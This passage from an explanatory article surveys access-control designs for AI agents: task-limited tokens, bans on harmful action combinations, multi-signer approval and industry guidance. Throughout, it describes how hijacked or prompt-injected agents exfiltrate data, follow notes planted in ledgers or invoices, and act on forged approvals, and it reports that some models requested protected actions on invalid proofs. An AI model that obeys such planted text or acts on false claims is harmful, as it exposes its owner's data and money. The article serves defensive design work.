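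They then simulated 2,000 delegations in a system with 8,100 possible actions. When the agents shared one token, a hijacked subagent could reach all 8,100. With task-limited tokens, it could reach exactly the actions its task needed, an average of 1.5. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and took less than three millionths of a second per decision, so the checks would not slow an agent noticeably.

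The large gap follows from the design, since a task-limited token permits only the actions it lists. It also depends on the size of the simulated system and on a very weak comparison, in which one token gave access to everything and the model decided how to use it. Agents with separate, fixed permissions would fall somewhere between the two. The more useful result is how access changes when tools are added. If Ana connects a payroll tool, every agent with the shared token can reach it, but a subagent with a task-limited token gains no new access.

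Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells software of this kind, and they tested the broker in a synthetic environment with no live model. They found that a stolen token still worked if the attacker could pose as the agent it was bound to, so the broker's protection depends on how reliably it identifies agents.

### Allowed actions that combine into harm

An agent with only two permissions can still do damage by combining them. Suppose Ana's mail agent is allowed to read customer records and send email to outsiders, because it needs both permissions to answer enquiries. An attacker who controls the agent can steal her customer list by making the agent read the records and email them out.

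Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds a check for such combinations. Software outside the model records which kinds of action have taken place during a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair or sequence. Delegating the second step to another agent doesn't get around the check. If *R* stands for the permitted resources, *A* for the permitted kinds of action, *D* for the permitted classes of data and *X* for the forbidden combinations, an agent that receives authority from another gets

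(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

Each time one agent delegates to another, permissions shrink and prohibitions accumulate. Past spending also reduces the limit passed on, so an agent that has used €300 of a €900 limit can pass on at most €600. Muruaga proves that under these rules the reach of a compromise can't grow along a chain of delegation. But if the agent splits the job between two others, both must draw on the same €600, or together they could spend €1,200.

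The next table shows how often attacks succeeded. The first three rows come from a fixed set of test cases. For the last two, Muruaga inserted a malicious action into a live agent's work to simulate an attacker taking over its model.

| Attack | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| Stealing data, with one rule missing | 100% | 39.9% |
| Harm through a single action | 100% | 60.4% |
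| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The checks also blocked legitimate work. The share of user tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points under the strict settings, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. In the banking tests, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% under the strict settings.

The result in the second row depends heavily on a complete list of rules. Muruaga wrote between three and nine forbidden pairs for each setting, plus up to eight longer sequences, and accepts that another team might choose differently. An attack that reads data in one session and sends it out in the next still works, because the record restarts with each session. Ana would have to lift the ban on reading records and then sending email for the mail agent, because answering enquiries requires that sequence. She would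 do better to let the agent email only the customer whose record it has read.

Muruaga also tested a rival system, Progent, which checks each tool call against handwritten rules. Progent also stopped every attack, and agents completed about as many tasks with it in the two settings where Muruaga compared task completion. The tests support putting checks outside the model, but they don't establish that rules about combinations of tools work better than careful rules about single tools.

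### Sending, authorizing and executing

Zhu and colleagues separate three powers that the ownership rule treats as one: sending an agent a message, authorizing an action, and executing it. In their reimbursement example, one agent can carry the approval, two others can sign it, and a fourth can ask the payment tool for the money. All four could belong to one company without sharing any of these powers.

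The route a message took made little difference if its final wording stayed the same. When agents along the way could rewrite it, results varied by model and route. For GPT-5.4, the rate of completed actions based on false claims differed by 33 percentage points between two routes. Because the comparison used only 30 tasks, it is weak evidence about any particular route, but it suggests that an owner should worry more about who can change a message than who can deliver it.

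To measure the second power, Zhu and colleagues define the *authority cut*, the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid approval of a false claim. If each set *Q* contains enough signers to approve an action *x*, and |*Q*| is the number of signers in it, the cut is

*κ*(*x*) = min |*Q*|

The cut is one if a single signer can approve, and two if any two of three must.

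The cut limits which approvals an attacker can produce, but it doesn't predict what a model will do. Nemotron and Llama requested the protected action in more than half of the trials with an invalid proof, while GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8% and Claude in none. The tool refused every such request. Models could sometimes notice that an approval was out of date, because the date was in the text, but only the tool could verify a signature.

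A false claim with valid signatures passed the same check. In a test with Llama, attackers succeeded every time they controlled enough signers and never when they controlled fewer. Zhu and colleagues excluded other models from this test partly because of how those models behaved, so the 100% success rate is not typical.

Requiring more signers may also prevent justified actions. In an earlier test with a two-of-three rule, Claude went ahead with only 0.8% of them.

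### When several signers count as one

The authority cut assumes that each signer holds its credentials independently. Suppose Ana requires two of three agents to approve a payment, and each has a 1% chance of compromise in a given month. If the three are independent, the chance that an attacker controls at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

With a single signer, the risk would be 1%. If all three keys are on one OpenClaw gateway with a 1% chance of compromise, the risk is back to about 1%, because one break-in is enough to get all three, however many signatures the policy requires.

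Moving one key to Ana's phone wouldn't help, because the two keys left on the gateway are enough to approve a payment. She would need a rule that always requires the phone and at least one agent, so that an attacker would have to break into two places.

The software in Zhu and colleagues' design counts several signatures from one identity only once. It can't detect that three identities keep their keys in the same place, so the owner has to check that. Separate keys also don't help if all three agents approve a payment because they read the same false invoice. The calculation assumes that an uncompromised signer won't approve a claim without evidence, which is a strong assumption to make about a model.

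### Where current guidance draws the line

Recent guidance also says that having the same owner isn't enough reason for agents to trust each other, though some of it doesn't go as far as limiting authority to single tasks. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* groups agents by risk into public, internal operational and privileged zones. Ana's website assistant, calendar agent and banking agent would each go into a different zone. Agents accept instructions only from coordinators that the owner has authorized, and network controls and caller identity checks both enforce this.

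AWS lists as a common mistake guarding only the agents that face outsiders while "treating all internal agents as implicitly trusted". This nearly describes the ownership rule. But a zone is still a group of agents, and it is meant to contain a compromised agent within the zone, not to protect the other agents there.

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a narrower boundary for Cloudflare, a network and security company, in which each run of a task gets its own authority. People write a template for each type of task, and when a run starts, software limits the template to what the person who started the run is allowed to do. The agent loses more authority once it asks for protected data.

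In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's nightly report with a company's ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. It starts with permission to open a support case with the processor, but software removes that permission before the model sees the report. When the agent later tries to follow a note planted in a ledger and attach the account history to a support case, the software blocks the attempt. The agent can still post its summary, but only as a status and totals, with no free text that could hide a customer's details.

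Silverlock accepts that data could still leak if attackers took over an approved destination or found a route that the software doesn't cover. He proposes the model but reports no tests of it. He also regards agents that serve several people with different permissions as an unsolved case. If one colleague is allowed to see revenue figures and another isn't, an agent that has read them for the first could reveal them to the second. The agent can avoid this by using only what both are allowed to see, but then it is less useful to each of them.

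King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026) make the clearest statement against the ownership rule in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, which is about dealings between organisations. They write that belonging to the same trust domain "does not imply universal trust between agents", so software should authenticate and authorize each interaction. They also recommend tokens that expire after minutes or hours, and limits on how many times an agent's authority may pass to another agent.

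King and colleagues submitted the draft in March to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft carries little formal weight because they submitted it as individuals, its official record shows no working group endorsement, and it expired in September. They also concede that an operator's own methods may be sufficient where that operator controls everything.

### Who writes the grants

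In Silverlock's design, software helps staff decide which permissions each task needs by comparing their templates with what agents did. If a permission goes unused over many successful runs, the software suggests removing it from the template. If work keeps failing for lack of a permission, it may suggest adding one. A person makes the decision because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine, and an unused permission might be there for a rare emergency.

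Ana has no policy staff, and writing her own rules might not protect her any better. In Yan's study, people who set rules in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's excessive behaviour than people who approved each action, though the study doesn't establish why.

Rules also need to cover the right tools. Yan had a model label 100 unfamiliar tools by what they do, such as deleting or sending, and its labels exactly matched people's for 69 of them. If a tool can delete files but its label leaves that out, a rule against deleting won't stop it.

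Software could instead set an agent's permissions based on its task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies gave employees broad roles because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can choose the permissions when it assigns the work and withhold credentials that even a very capable agent could otherwise misuse.

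Agents today often get much broader permissions than their tasks require. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to make one specific transfer, but whose bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers in general. The paper proposes that each service work out from the user's own words which request to expect, and accept only that request.

### When the task is vague

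Software can derive a grant from an instruction like "pay the supplier €640". If Ana writes "sort out Thursday", it can't determine whether she means to allow cancelling a fitting or issuing a refund. If the agent's own model wrote the grant, text that misled the model could also widen its authority.

Checking whether an action is relevant to the task doesn't solve this either. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that an action can be relevant without being authorized. A refund might well help sort out Thursday, but Ana may not want to give one. A safer grant for a vague task would let the agent read her calendar and propose changes.

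Clear tasks can also turn out to need more than anyone expected. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that agents discover new subgoals as they work, so designers have to choose between giving too much authority and interrupting the work. Suppose a task takes five actions, and the grant has an independent 95% chance of covering each one. The chance that the agent has to stop and ask for more is

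1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

At 20 tasks a day, Ana would get four or five such requests. That is far fewer than 1,000 approvals, but these are the requests an attacker would most like her to accept. In Silverlock's design, she couldn't widen the authority of a running task and would have to authorize a new task in a separate environment, which makes it harder for the text that misled the first agent to influence the second.

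### Harm within the grant

A task-limited token does not stop a harmful action that the task permits, which is why 60.4% of the single-action attacks in Muruaga's tests still succeeded. In the tests with a live agent, 18 attacks succeeded, 12 of them by adding an unwanted calendar event during a task that allowed the agent to add events. Muruaga's software checks the kind of action and the resource, but not details such as the date or the guest list.

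Ana's grant was tighter because it fixed the payee and the maximum amount. But suppose the supplier's invoices include €260 for oak she never ordered. The total is €900, which is within the limit, and the money goes to the right account. Ana loses €260 even though every token is valid and every agent stays within its authority.

To catch this, the software needs a record that the supplier can't change. The office agent's token lets it read the October orders, so the software around it could compare the invoices with the orders before the bookkeeping agent sees them. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining this kind of factual check with proof of identity and limited authority, though they haven't tested the combination. Ordinary software should make the comparison where it can, because a model that reads the invoice could follow instructions hidden in it.
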